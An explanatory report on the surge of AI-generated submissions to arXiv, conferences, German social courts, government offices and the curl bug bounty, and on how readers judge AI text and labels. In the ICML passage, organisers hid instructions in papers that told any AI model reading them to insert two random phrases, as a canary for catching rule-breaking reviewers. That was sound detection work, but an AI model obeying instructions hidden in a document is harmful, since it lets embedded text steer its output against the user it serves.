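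More researchers are also publishing alone. In the first nine months of 2026, single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics, while papers with several authors rose by 33% and 13%. In quantitative biology, single-author papers rose by 44% even though the total fell. AI may be doing work that a student or co-author used to do. Contaldi is the only author of his own paper, for example, and an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote a complete draft in under four hours, with about 60 messages from him. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

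The timing and the differences between fields both suggest that AI caused the rise in submissions, but submission counts don't show which papers used AI or whether the papers are any good. Some of the extra mathematics papers may well be valuable.

### Why a limit per account changes little

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that arXiv would respond by limiting each submitter to two new papers a month from 1 October 2026. Rejected papers count towards the limit. In September, arXiv had received 40,363 papers, twice as many as two years earlier, and they had generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators.

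Contaldi's data suggest that the limit can't undo the increase in mathematics papers. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author who appeared on at least three papers that month. If the limit had removed all of these papers, about 6,275 would have remained, 59% more than a year earlier. The real effect must be far smaller, because prolific authors can still post two papers each. Co-authors can also take turns to submit, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

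Contaldi attributes two thirds of the growth in mathematics to more distinct authors, but these may be existing authors who post more often. If 100,000 mathematicians each post one paper a year at random times, about 8,000 of them appear in any month. If they all start posting two a year, about 15,000 appear, most of them with a single paper. Output doubles, but a limit of 24 papers a year would affect almost nobody.

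Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at about 42,000, even higher than September's.

arXiv has tightened other rules too. Its computer science section now takes review articles and opinion-style "position papers" only after a journal or conference has accepted them, The Decoder reports. According to 404 Media, arXiv explained that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write." The rule spares arXiv's moderators by leaving the reading to journals and conferences. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI content, such as invented references. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

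Avasthi (2026) objects that the monthly limit lets moderators' spare time determine how much science enters the record. The limit does seem unfair to a researcher who finishes three good papers in a month, but arXiv can't tell that researcher from someone with three bad ones unless somebody reads the papers.

### Reviews written with AI

Reviewers also use AI. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's detector on the papers and reviews for ICLR 2026. The detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

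Pangram benefits from such findings, but its detector classified none of the conference's human reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated, so false alarms are probably rare. It is harder to tell whether AI wrote a review from scratch or reworded a reviewer's own notes. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which five detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written after AI had only polished them.

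Reviews that contained more AI text gave papers higher scores. Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers let AI decide the score. But hurried or inexperienced reviewers might use more AI and also be more lenient.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. The conference banned some reviewers from using AI and allowed others to use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. The main track included 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either policy. The organisers moved a random tenth of these papers to the policy that banned AI and compared them with the rest.

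| Average result | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected or withdrawn | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| Paper's score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Quality of review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Allowing reviewers to use AI made almost no difference to the conference's decisions or scores. Reviews were about 7% longer when AI was allowed, and the senior researchers who supervised the reviewers rated them slightly better, perhaps partly because they were longer. The organisers also randomly assigned some willing reviewers to a policy and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores and quality ratings were again nearly identical.

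But many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one prohibited use. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers reviewed under the ban, telling any AI model that read the file to include in its output two phrases chosen at random from about 170,000. This method caught 398 reviewers who were also authors, and the conference rejected 497 of their papers.

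The experiment therefore compared two policies and could have missed a considerable effect of AI itself. For the same 940 papers, Pangram classified 48% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, a gap of 13 percentage points. The results are compatible with a difference of up to 0.07 points in average score between the policies. If that difference came entirely from the 13% of reviews that the policy changed, AI could have shifted each of their scores by about half a point. The survey found a much larger gap in AI use, 69 percentage points, which would lower the maximum shift to about a tenth of a point. So limited AI help is probably harmless to decisions, but the experiment provides little evidence about fully AI-written reviews, which both policies prohibit.

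### Using AI scores as a first filter

Conferences could also use AI openly to decide which papers need the most attention. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested AIPR, a reviewing service he appears to be connected with. The service used a 100-point scale to score 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of which the conference had rejected. In 82% of random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher score. ICLR had rejected 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth. In a sample with the conference's normal acceptance rate, that figure would be about 96%.

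AIPR uses thousands of words of instructions, but a one-paragraph request to the same model worked almost as well on a subset of 100 papers. The shorter request's scores varied more when Georgantas repeated the test.

Agreement with reviewers is an imperfect test because reviewers often disagree. Georgantas cites experiments at another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, which suggest that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review process. If Emi's estimate is right, AI wrote about a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews, so some of the agreement may be between language models.

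Georgantas proposes using the score only as a reason to give weak papers a second look. If a conference rejected the lowest-scoring papers unread, reviewers would have accepted about 4% of the rejected papers. Authors could also run the same check themselves and keep rewriting until the score went up.

Finding a specific error is harder than spotting a generally weak paper. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal founded by AI agents, whose referees saw only the text of each paper. The referees flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected drafts, so a flag was almost useless for telling them apart. People can miss errors too. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught an error that the organisers had planted.

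### Author limits and videos

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference on the mathematics of computation, had about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules, so it limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission and made every paper public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

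The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665 papers, slightly more than the organisers expected. There might have been more without the limit on papers per author, but few people would have written six papers for one conference. As on arXiv, the limit doesn't reduce submissions from a large number of people who submit one or two papers each.

STOC also requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The organisers' reason is that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. The instructions allow AI to help with the slides but require a listed author to appear and speak. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

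The video is a signal that takes effort to produce, as tailored cover letters once were, but it also takes up reviewers' time. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The requirement is harder on authors who speak English less well than they write it, including some who benefit most from AI writing tools. Reviewers also can't ask follow-up questions of a recording, so a determined author could rehearse a script written by a chatbot.

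ICLR has grown even faster. STOC's organisers report 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027, three times as many as the year before. ICLR now lets each author submit at most 20 papers, and only one of those may lack an author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no such author. The conference rejected a quarter of these before full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate for papers by its own reviewers.

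This rule ties submissions to the supply of reviewers more directly than a simple limit does. But it favours people with established colleagues, and Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that relying on status could undo AI's benefits for outsiders. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that experienced researchers might now sell or give their names to papers they didn't work on.

### What a journal certifies

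Bichler and Gopal offer a mathematical model of what journals contribute when papers become cheap. They compare a repository, which only makes papers visible, with a platform where AI checks their technical validity and a journal that also has accountable experts judge their significance. Authors divide their effort between substance (x) and presentation (y), and the chance that a journal accepts a paper is

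chance = e(π₀ + s_x·x + s_y·y)

Here e is the intensity of expert assessment, π₀ is a baseline, and s_x and s_y measure how strongly reviewers respond to substance and presentation.

In the model, a journal leads to more worthwhile research than an AI-checked platform only if reviewers reward presentation weakly enough compared with substance. When presentation takes less time, reviewers usually have to reward it even less for this to hold. For example, suppose ten hours of extra experiments raise the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, and ten hours of rewriting raise it by 5. An author with ten hours left runs the experiments. If AI cuts a rewrite to two hours, the author has time for five, which add 25 points if each helps as much as the last. The same reviewing habits now lead the author to polish the paper instead of running the experiments. In practice, the third rewrite adds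 less than the first, which weakens the effect.

Bichler and Gopal suggest review forms on which reviewers assess the contribution first, separately from the writing. Reviewers who ignore good writing give up some information about quality, but they would lose little with AI-assisted papers, judging by the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found.

A journal's approval can also lose its value suddenly, in the same kind of spiral as in Akerlof's market for used cars. If the journal accepts more worthless papers, publishing there helps an author's career less, so fewer good researchers submit.

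The model is theoretical and assumes that AI makes research easier to carry out and present, but doesn't make it easier to judge which questions matter. One experiment that Bichler and Gopal describe supports this assumption for now. AI agents produced 936 studies, which blinded raters scored above recent human preprints for experimental rigour but below them for novelty and significance. If AI gets better at choosing questions, the assumption will fail.

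### Proofs that a computer can check

Bichler and Gopal checked some of their algebra with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, a referee doesn't have to search it for errors, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The referee still has to read the definitions and the theorem, because the computer may have verified a slightly different claim from the one in the paper. Somebody also has to translate the proof into Lean, but AI can increasingly do that.

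Mathematics has had the largest surge in submissions, and it is also the field where computers can do most of the checking. In machine learning, a reviewer with enough computing power can rerun an experiment, but the result may still depend on a badly chosen comparison. In biology, software can recalculate the statistics but can't establish that the researchers actually took the measurements.

People still have to judge a paper after its proof has been verified. Verification doesn't show that the authors understand the proof, which is why STOC wants a video. It also doesn't show that anyone needed the result, and ICLR's organisers complain that current AI systems have poor taste in research questions. If all 8,203 of September's mathematics papers had come with verified proofs, journal editors would still have had to choose among them, without being able to reject any for a mistake in the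 proof.

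## Government offices, courts and software projects

Unlike a journal editor, who can reject a correct proof because nobody needs it, a welfare office can't reject a valid claim for being uninteresting, and a court has to decide even a hopeless case. The volunteers who maintain widely used software have no such legal duty, but if they ignore a correct security report, everyone who runs the software may be at risk. Like the organisations on Narayanan's list, welfare offices, courts and software maintainers relied on the effort of writing to limit how many submissions they received.

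### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office can handle 1,000 requests a month and receives 950. If requests rise by 10%, to 1,045, a backlog forms and grows by 45 a month. It reaches 540 after a year and 1,080 after two, when a new request waits more than a month before anyone opens it. The backlog keeps growing until the office works faster or people send fewer requests.

Longer requests also add to the backlog. If each takes 10% more time, the same staff can handle only about 909 a month. With 1,045 arriving, the backlog grows by about 136 a month, three times as fast as it would if requests took no extra time.

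The social courts of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, fell behind in this way in 2025. These courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) records 66,308 new claims, 9.3% more than in 2024, and 62,755 closed ones, so the backlog grew after four years of decline. It would have grown by fewer than 300 claims if the courts had closed as many as in 2024, but they closed 5% fewer, perhaps because judges had to put ordinary claims aside for urgent applications.

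### Surges in requests to governments

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for surges like this in 12 countries. An AI model suggested 2,288 candidate services in 13 areas of government, from taxes to planning. Other AI models researched these, and a person reviewed the results. A service counted only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, if there was evidence that requests had changed, and if an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI. 84 cases met all three conditions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources blamed it in the other 26.

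Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. In most cases, people used a chatbot to write the text and did everything else themselves. The method probably overrepresents such cases, because officials can often recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form with short boxes.

The 84 cases can't show that AI caused the surges. Each was included because somebody had already blamed AI, so counting them doesn't test whether the blame was right. Only 25 have yearly figures, and some of those figures were rising before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI and can all see that letters have become longer, so they might easily attribute an increase to AI when a recession or a new law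 had caused it. A better test would compare services that accept free text with similar ones that require an in-person visit.

American courts provide more direct evidence. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) describes a study by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, who ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram's detector. The share flagged as containing AI writing rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Some of the people who filed the flagged documents would have gone to court anyway.

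One of the 84 cases concerns freedom-of-information requests in Australia. A chatbot can write a request in seconds, while officials may spend days finding the documents and removing legally protected information. The government considered bringing back a fee, citing a wave of AI-generated requests, and opposition politicians called its plans undemocratic. A fee would discourage people who send hundreds of requests, but also a citizen with a single question about a local grant. The case doesn't show that fees work, because Schmitz and colleagues describe the fee as effective in one passage and as only under consideration in others.

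### German social courts

Urgent applications to social courts in North Rhine-Westphalia rose by 55% in 2025, and AI explains only part of the rise, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. People make an urgent application when they can't wait for an ordinary judgment, for example because a job centre has stopped their payments. Schmitz and colleagues also report the 55% figure, but too broadly, as a rise in caseloads at some German social courts that the courts largely blame on AI.

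Across Germany, ordinary claims rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%, according to a survey cited in *Sozialgerichte* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026). *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent cases against job centres rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025.

Nobody counts how many of these applications AI wrote. Germany's federal government told parliament that it had no concrete findings of a recent increase. The courts' explanation therefore depends on what judges notice, although some signs are obvious. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), a report by Hesse's higher social court, the Hessisches Landessozialgericht, describes very long submissions with invented facts and faulty references. When a judge asks a question, the reply is often incomplete and contains another long AI-generated text with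 new mistakes. Judges have to read all of it and follow the arguments.

There are other plausible causes. The Hesse court also mentions the weak economy and the rising cost of living, and Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) adds changes in benefit law.

*Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) reports a warning from the president of Germany's highest social court that urgent applications could block the courts. The courts have coped with more cases before. Hesse's lower social courts received 27,879 cases in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and 20,330 in 2025. Even if the high rate of early 2026 continued all year, they would receive only about 24,600. The president of Duisburg's social court largely blames AI for the jump in urgent cases there, but the court's *Pressebericht 2025* (Sozialgericht Duisburg, 2026) shows that the backlog rose by just 4.4% and the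 average case length fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. If that average includes urgent cases, the increase in their number explains some of the fall, because they finish quickly.

### People whom paperwork used to exclude

Some of the new claims come from people who were always entitled to make them. Before AI, they had to learn the rules, fill in the forms and put up with the stress of dealing with officials repeatedly. People with strong claims may have given up because they were ill or could not write formal German. Freedman (2026) points out in *Drowning in slop* that governments often make their procedures difficult on purpose to ration demand. Some budgets depend on this rationing. Britain's welfare department, for example, bases its spending plans on past numbers of claimants.

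Claimants often had no realistic option of using a lawyer instead. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. The state pays a lawyer 42 euros for advising a person on a low income. The judges' association accepts that a chatbot can really help people who struggle with the language. The Hesse court thinks the shortage of lawyers is one reason why claimants use AI so much.

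Many claims are also justified. Sell reports that about a third of the court cases against job centres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction, as did between a quarter and a third of the objections that people first made to the job centre itself. Half of those successful objections were due to a mistake or omission by the authority. In Hesse, claimants won fully or partly in only 16% of judgments, but only 22% of claims ended in a judgment. Many of the others ended in a settlement, a concession by the authority or a withdrawal.

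If AI led to 1,000 extra claims against job centres, and these succeeded only half as often as the claims of 2025, about 167 people would get a wrong decision corrected, and the other 833 claims would fail after taking up the court's time. The courts would correct more mistakes, even though the average claim would be worse. Everyone would also wait longer, which can be serious. Freedman reports that complaints to employment tribunals in Britain rose by 39% in a year, and that tribunals are now scheduling hearings for 2029.

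Chatbots can also harm the people they help go to court. The judges' association has seen them recommend an urgent court application to someone who had not yet applied to the job centre. Chatbots often fail to mention that people must register as unemployed before receiving unemployment benefit. Some claimants ignore the court's requests for documents because they trust the chatbot more than the judge.

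### Security reports

The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it, an arrangement called a bug bounty. AI made it possible to write a convincing report without understanding the code. In January 2026, lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg said that curl had received seven reports within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. If each of the seven took two hours to assess, the work would have taken one volunteer 14 of those 16 hours.

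Stenberg had tried milder measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a question to the form about whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could come back the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January.

Even then, some AI-assisted reports were good. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections, although nobody could tell what share of the total they were. Maintainers also began to get better tools. By May, Anthropic was offering open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as part of a security programme called Project Glasswing.

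By late 2026, repairing real flaws had become a large part of the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so the fixed flaws made up only about 4% of the two groups together. The list may be missing some fixes, and some reports may be wrong or trivial. Even when a report is correct, somebody has to reproduce the flaw, change the code without breaking anything else and release a new version.

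A perfect filter would have solved the problem curl had in January by removing the false reports. It would be no use to a maintainer with 50 valid reports, who needs help fixing the flaws. A rule that discourages people from reporting would only leave flaws undiscovered or known to attackers.

### Choosing a remedy

Social courts receive both hopeless claims and justified ones, and some of the justified claims are hard to find in a badly written document. Saxony's courts have received submissions of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). A remedy that suits one kind of claim can be useless or harmful for another.

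| Remedy | Speed | Effect | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast, unless the law has to change | Fewer speculative requests, but not shorter ones | People with little money |
| Limits per person | Fast | Stops a few people from sending a great many requests | People with several genuine claims |
| Identity checks | Fast where most people have a digital identity, slow elsewhere | Makes limits and bans harder to evade | People without documents or internet access, and those who need anonymity |
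| More staff | Slow | Reduces any backlog, whatever caused it | Nobody |
| AI triage | Fairly fast for small tasks | Speeds up sorting and checking | People whose case the software misjudges |

A refundable deposit could work well for a bug bounty because it would deter only people who send reports without checking them. Suppose the bounty is $1,000 and 1% of unchecked reports are right, so each earns $10 on average. If reporters must pay a $20 deposit and lose it when the report is wrong, an unchecked report loses $9.80 on average. A researcher who is right half the time still makes an average of $490 per report.

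The same deposit would work badly in a benefits court. Somebody whose payments have stopped may have an excellent case but no money for a deposit, even a refundable one. Several German politicians nevertheless favour some kind of fee. In November 2026, the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, and the newspaper taz mentions a possible "protective fee". *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes it as a contribution that applicants would pay themselves. If the fee applied only to AI-written applications, applicants would have the same reason to hide their use of AI as curl's reporters did.

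The Hesse court suggests charging everyone a fee and giving legal aid to those who can't pay, as other German courts do. It argues that claimants now lose nothing by pursuing an absurd case, and that higher payments would attract lawyers, who could talk people out of hopeless claims and write shorter submissions. The argument about lawyers is good, but 37% of new cases in Hesse in early 2026 were about benefits for people in need, and most of those claimants would presumably qualify for legal aid. The fee would then deter them mainly by requiring an extra application, which a chatbot could also write. German courts also grant legal aid only if a case has a reasonable chance of success, so a judge would still have to look at the case.

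Limits per person, like submission caps at conferences, do little about a large number of people who each send one request. They work better against organised campaigns. Schmitz and colleagues found a few of these, including mass challenges to American voters' registrations. An identity check makes the limit harder to evade with a new account, but it might stop an employee from anonymously reporting a security flaw in their own company's software.

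Hiring more staff helps with both justified and unjustified requests, but it has to start early. In an example unrelated to AI, new cases in Bavaria's administrative courts rose from 30,388 in 2022 to 57,792 in 2025. The state government considered its own courts well prepared because they had expanded their staff by about 60% since 2016, according to a document of the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag.

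AI triage is quicker to introduce. The Hesse court would like software to shorten long submissions, check references to earlier judgments and examine claimants' income and assets. Checking references seems fairly safe, since the software only has to check whether a judgment exists and supports the point. Summaries are riskier, because a claimant could lose the case if the summary omits a crucial detail, such as a mention on page 212 that their electricity will be cut off on Friday. If judges still have to read everything, the summary saves them little time.

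Governments had already introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and had imposed fees, limits or other obstacles in 14. Schmitz and colleagues expect obstacles to become the usual response, because little else works quickly once a surge has begun. Freedman fears this too, and worries that the people who most need help will suffer.

The judges' association proposes an online application with assistance for people whose claims are justified but badly presented. A form could ask whether the person has applied to the job centre, when the payments stopped and how much money is left, and request a copy of the decision. The judge would get two pages instead of 300, and the claimant would not need a lawyer or a chatbot to write them. Job centres could also prevent some claims by making fewer mistakes in their first decisions.

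## How readers decide what to trust

A judge has to read all of a 300-page submission, but someone looking for a recipe can stop after ten words. People who read for themselves usually start by choosing a source, even if that only means tapping a link from a friend or a search engine. They then glance at the style and the author's name, decide whether to read on, and occasionally check a claim.

AI-generated text makes some of these steps harder than others. Readers can choose a familiar newspaper as easily as ever, but anyone can now fill an unknown website with hundreds of tidy articles under invented names. Judging an article at a glance becomes harder than any other step, so readers are more likely to waste time when they read on. Suppose six of the ten articles a reader opens are poor. The reader wastes half a minute in total if clumsy writing makes each one recognizable in five seconds,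 but six minutes if the writing is fluent and it takes a minute to notice that each article lacks substance.

### Whether people can tell

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated material from human work. On average, they did little better than chance. People were best at recognising artificial voices. All three accuracy estimates for voices were clearly above 50%, compared with three of the seven for images and only two of the 24 for text.

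The text result looks worse than it is, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of people instead of the number of judgements. In one study, two raters recognised AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two people, Ramos's method gives a range from about 33% to 100%, so their result doesn't count as better than chance. Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results. Still, average accuracy was 58% in the studies of essays, manuscripts and application statements, most of which used professional readers.

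Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a very different result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. Nine freelancers read 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with 30 that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written to the same titles. The four who never or hardly ever used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used AI for writing or editing, caught 93% and wrongly flagged only 3%, without any training or feedback.

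The five then judged another 240 articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or disguised with AI. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. Individuals were less reliable. One caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles, but only 17% of those by the newer o1-Pro and none of the disguised ones.

Both findings can be true because few people are like those five. If one reader in ten were as accurate as they were, and the rest only as accurate as the other four freelancers, average accuracy would be about 57%, almost the same as Ramos's 58%. The experiment also doesn't show that every frequent user has the skill, because the researchers recruited four of the five for having backgrounds similar to that of a freelancer who had already done extremely well.

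The five also knew what to look for and had to explain each answer in a paragraph, unlike someone casually reading the news. In a study of just 21 people that Ramos includes, those who knew they might be talking to a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

Where AI text is uncommon, even skilled readers would flag many human-written articles as AI-generated. About 9% of American newspaper articles contained AI text in 2025. If the five freelancers had read these newspapers with the same accuracy, roughly a quarter of the articles they flagged would have been human-written. For the less experienced four, 90% would have been, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

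### Signs that readers look for

The less experienced freelancers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than people, although it makes fewer. The experienced ones knew specific words that the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. When they judged o1-Pro's articles, they also looked for signs of a human writer. For example, journalists repeat "says", while the model tended to vary it with "notes" and "explains". Such signs go out of date, and anyone who knows them can edit them out.

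In pictures and videos, people mainly look for glitches. Zhixin Li and Jaime Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop for *Defective, Amplified, Contested*. Complaints about visual faults, such as merged bodies or an exit sign reading "expror", came up 108 times. Cruelty and other moral offences came up 92 times and incoherent stories 63 times, but false information only 39 times. Another 35 complaints were simply that AI had made the material.

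Li and Banks chose mostly forums about images and video, and searched for the phrase "AI slop". Their sample therefore leaves out people who never noticed that a video was AI-generated. It probably also overstates how useful glitches are for spotting AI content, and glitches will become rarer as the software improves.

When there are no glitches, people may judge whether something is AI-generated by whether they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes a test with AI-generated pictures from which the researchers had removed obvious defects. People tended to credit the works they liked to human artists, whether or not a human had made them. It isn't clear whether liking a picture made people think a human had made it, or thinking a human had made it made them like it.

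### What labels do to belief

Many platforms now require labels on realistic AI-generated images and video, which could save readers from having to guess whether something was made with AI. But people easily mistake a label about how something was made for a warning that it is false.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 16 headlines, half of them true, to 1,976 Americans. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of its accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for labelling it false. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and it also occurred when people had written the headlines. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as more accurate than the originals.

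In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when Altay and Gilardi explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had drafted it from the journalist's sources. People who got no explanation seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole article.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 Americans and Europeans to judge news posts with pictures. They compared people who saw labels on AI-generated pictures with people who saw none:

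| Post | Effect of using labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated picture | Fewer people believed it |
| True claim, AI-generated picture | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, human-made picture | More people believed it |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

People rejected false claims with AI-generated pictures slightly more often when the pictures were labelled (84.9%) than when they weren't (82.1%). But overall, those who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, because they treated a label as a sign of falsehood and a missing label as a sign of truth. Even so, 76% wanted such labels on real platforms.

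Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar side effect among 877 German Instagram users. Labels made people more doubtful that the events in AI-generated images had happened. They also made unlabelled images slightly more believable, an effect about a fifth as large. If that ratio held, the extra belief in five unlabelled fakes would cancel out the added doubt about one labelled fake. Altay and Gilardi found no such side effect for headlines, so it may be specific to images.

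Labels may do even less to weaken a full argument. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an "expert AI model" had written the message did not significantly change its effect on their opinions or how accurate they thought it was, although nearly all of them believed the label.

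This result may differ from the headline experiments because the word "expert" makes the AI sound reliable. A full message also gives readers reasons to weigh, while a headline offers little besides the label. Since the researchers had corrected any factual errors, ignoring the label did not harm readers.

A deepfake, by contrast, gives viewers a good reason to heed a warning. In an experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a fake video of an invented official admitting to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3. The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 after a warning that this particular video was fake, and −0.29 among people who saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession. More than a third of the video's effect therefore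 remained after the warning. But each group had at most 48 people, and some participants may have thought that a fictional official in a story about bribery was meant to be guilty.

### Origin and accuracy

Whether a person or an AI wrote a text can be evidence about whether it is true, but doesn't settle the question. In American newspapers, AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human ones to contain made-up claims. Suppose 1% of human articles and 8% of AI-generated ones contain such a claim. A reader who skips 100 AI-generated articles would avoid 8 that contain made-up claims and miss 92 that don't. Skipping them may make sense if there are plenty of human articles on the subject, but not if the only report of a local council meeting is AI-generated.

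Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews earlier work, likewise reports that warnings about misleading content discourage sharing more than labels that mention only AI. These warnings are harder to apply because somebody has to check the claim first, while software can sometimes identify AI-generated material without checking whether it is true.

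A newspaper can also lose readers by being honest about its use of AI. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), detailed statements about the use of AI lowered trust and subscriptions, while a one-line statement did about as well as none. About two thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, appears to discuss the same experiment and gives the sample as 34 readers, which is too few to settle the matter. These readers suggested showing the details only on request and labelling articles that used no AI.

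### An experiment with newspaper readers

Readers who can't judge individual items may go back to a source they trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this in early 2025 with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper that employs one of the four researchers. A total of 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short quiz. Half looked at three pairs of pictures and tried to identify which ones AI had generated. The other half had to name the countries shown in similar pictures.

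People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, barely better than the 25% they would have got by guessing among the four options. In the geography quiz, they got 88% right.

The AI quiz increased people's worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in all six news outlets and social media platforms in the survey, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. The figure in the study's 2025 abstract was 0.1. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell, by only 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

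Yet over the next three days, these readers visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often than those who took the geography quiz. The increase came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, and it faded over the following weeks. After five months, these readers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to still subscribe. About 3.5% of all the subscribers the researchers could track had left by then, so their quiz seems to have prevented about a third of cancellations, or roughly 37 per 3,000 people.

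Campante and colleagues explain how trust in a newspaper can fall while its value to readers rises. Suppose AI raises the share of false reports from 10% to 20% on unknown websites, but only from 2% to 3% in a careful newspaper. Readers have reason to trust the newspaper a little less, but its advantage over the websites has grown from 8 percentage points to 17.

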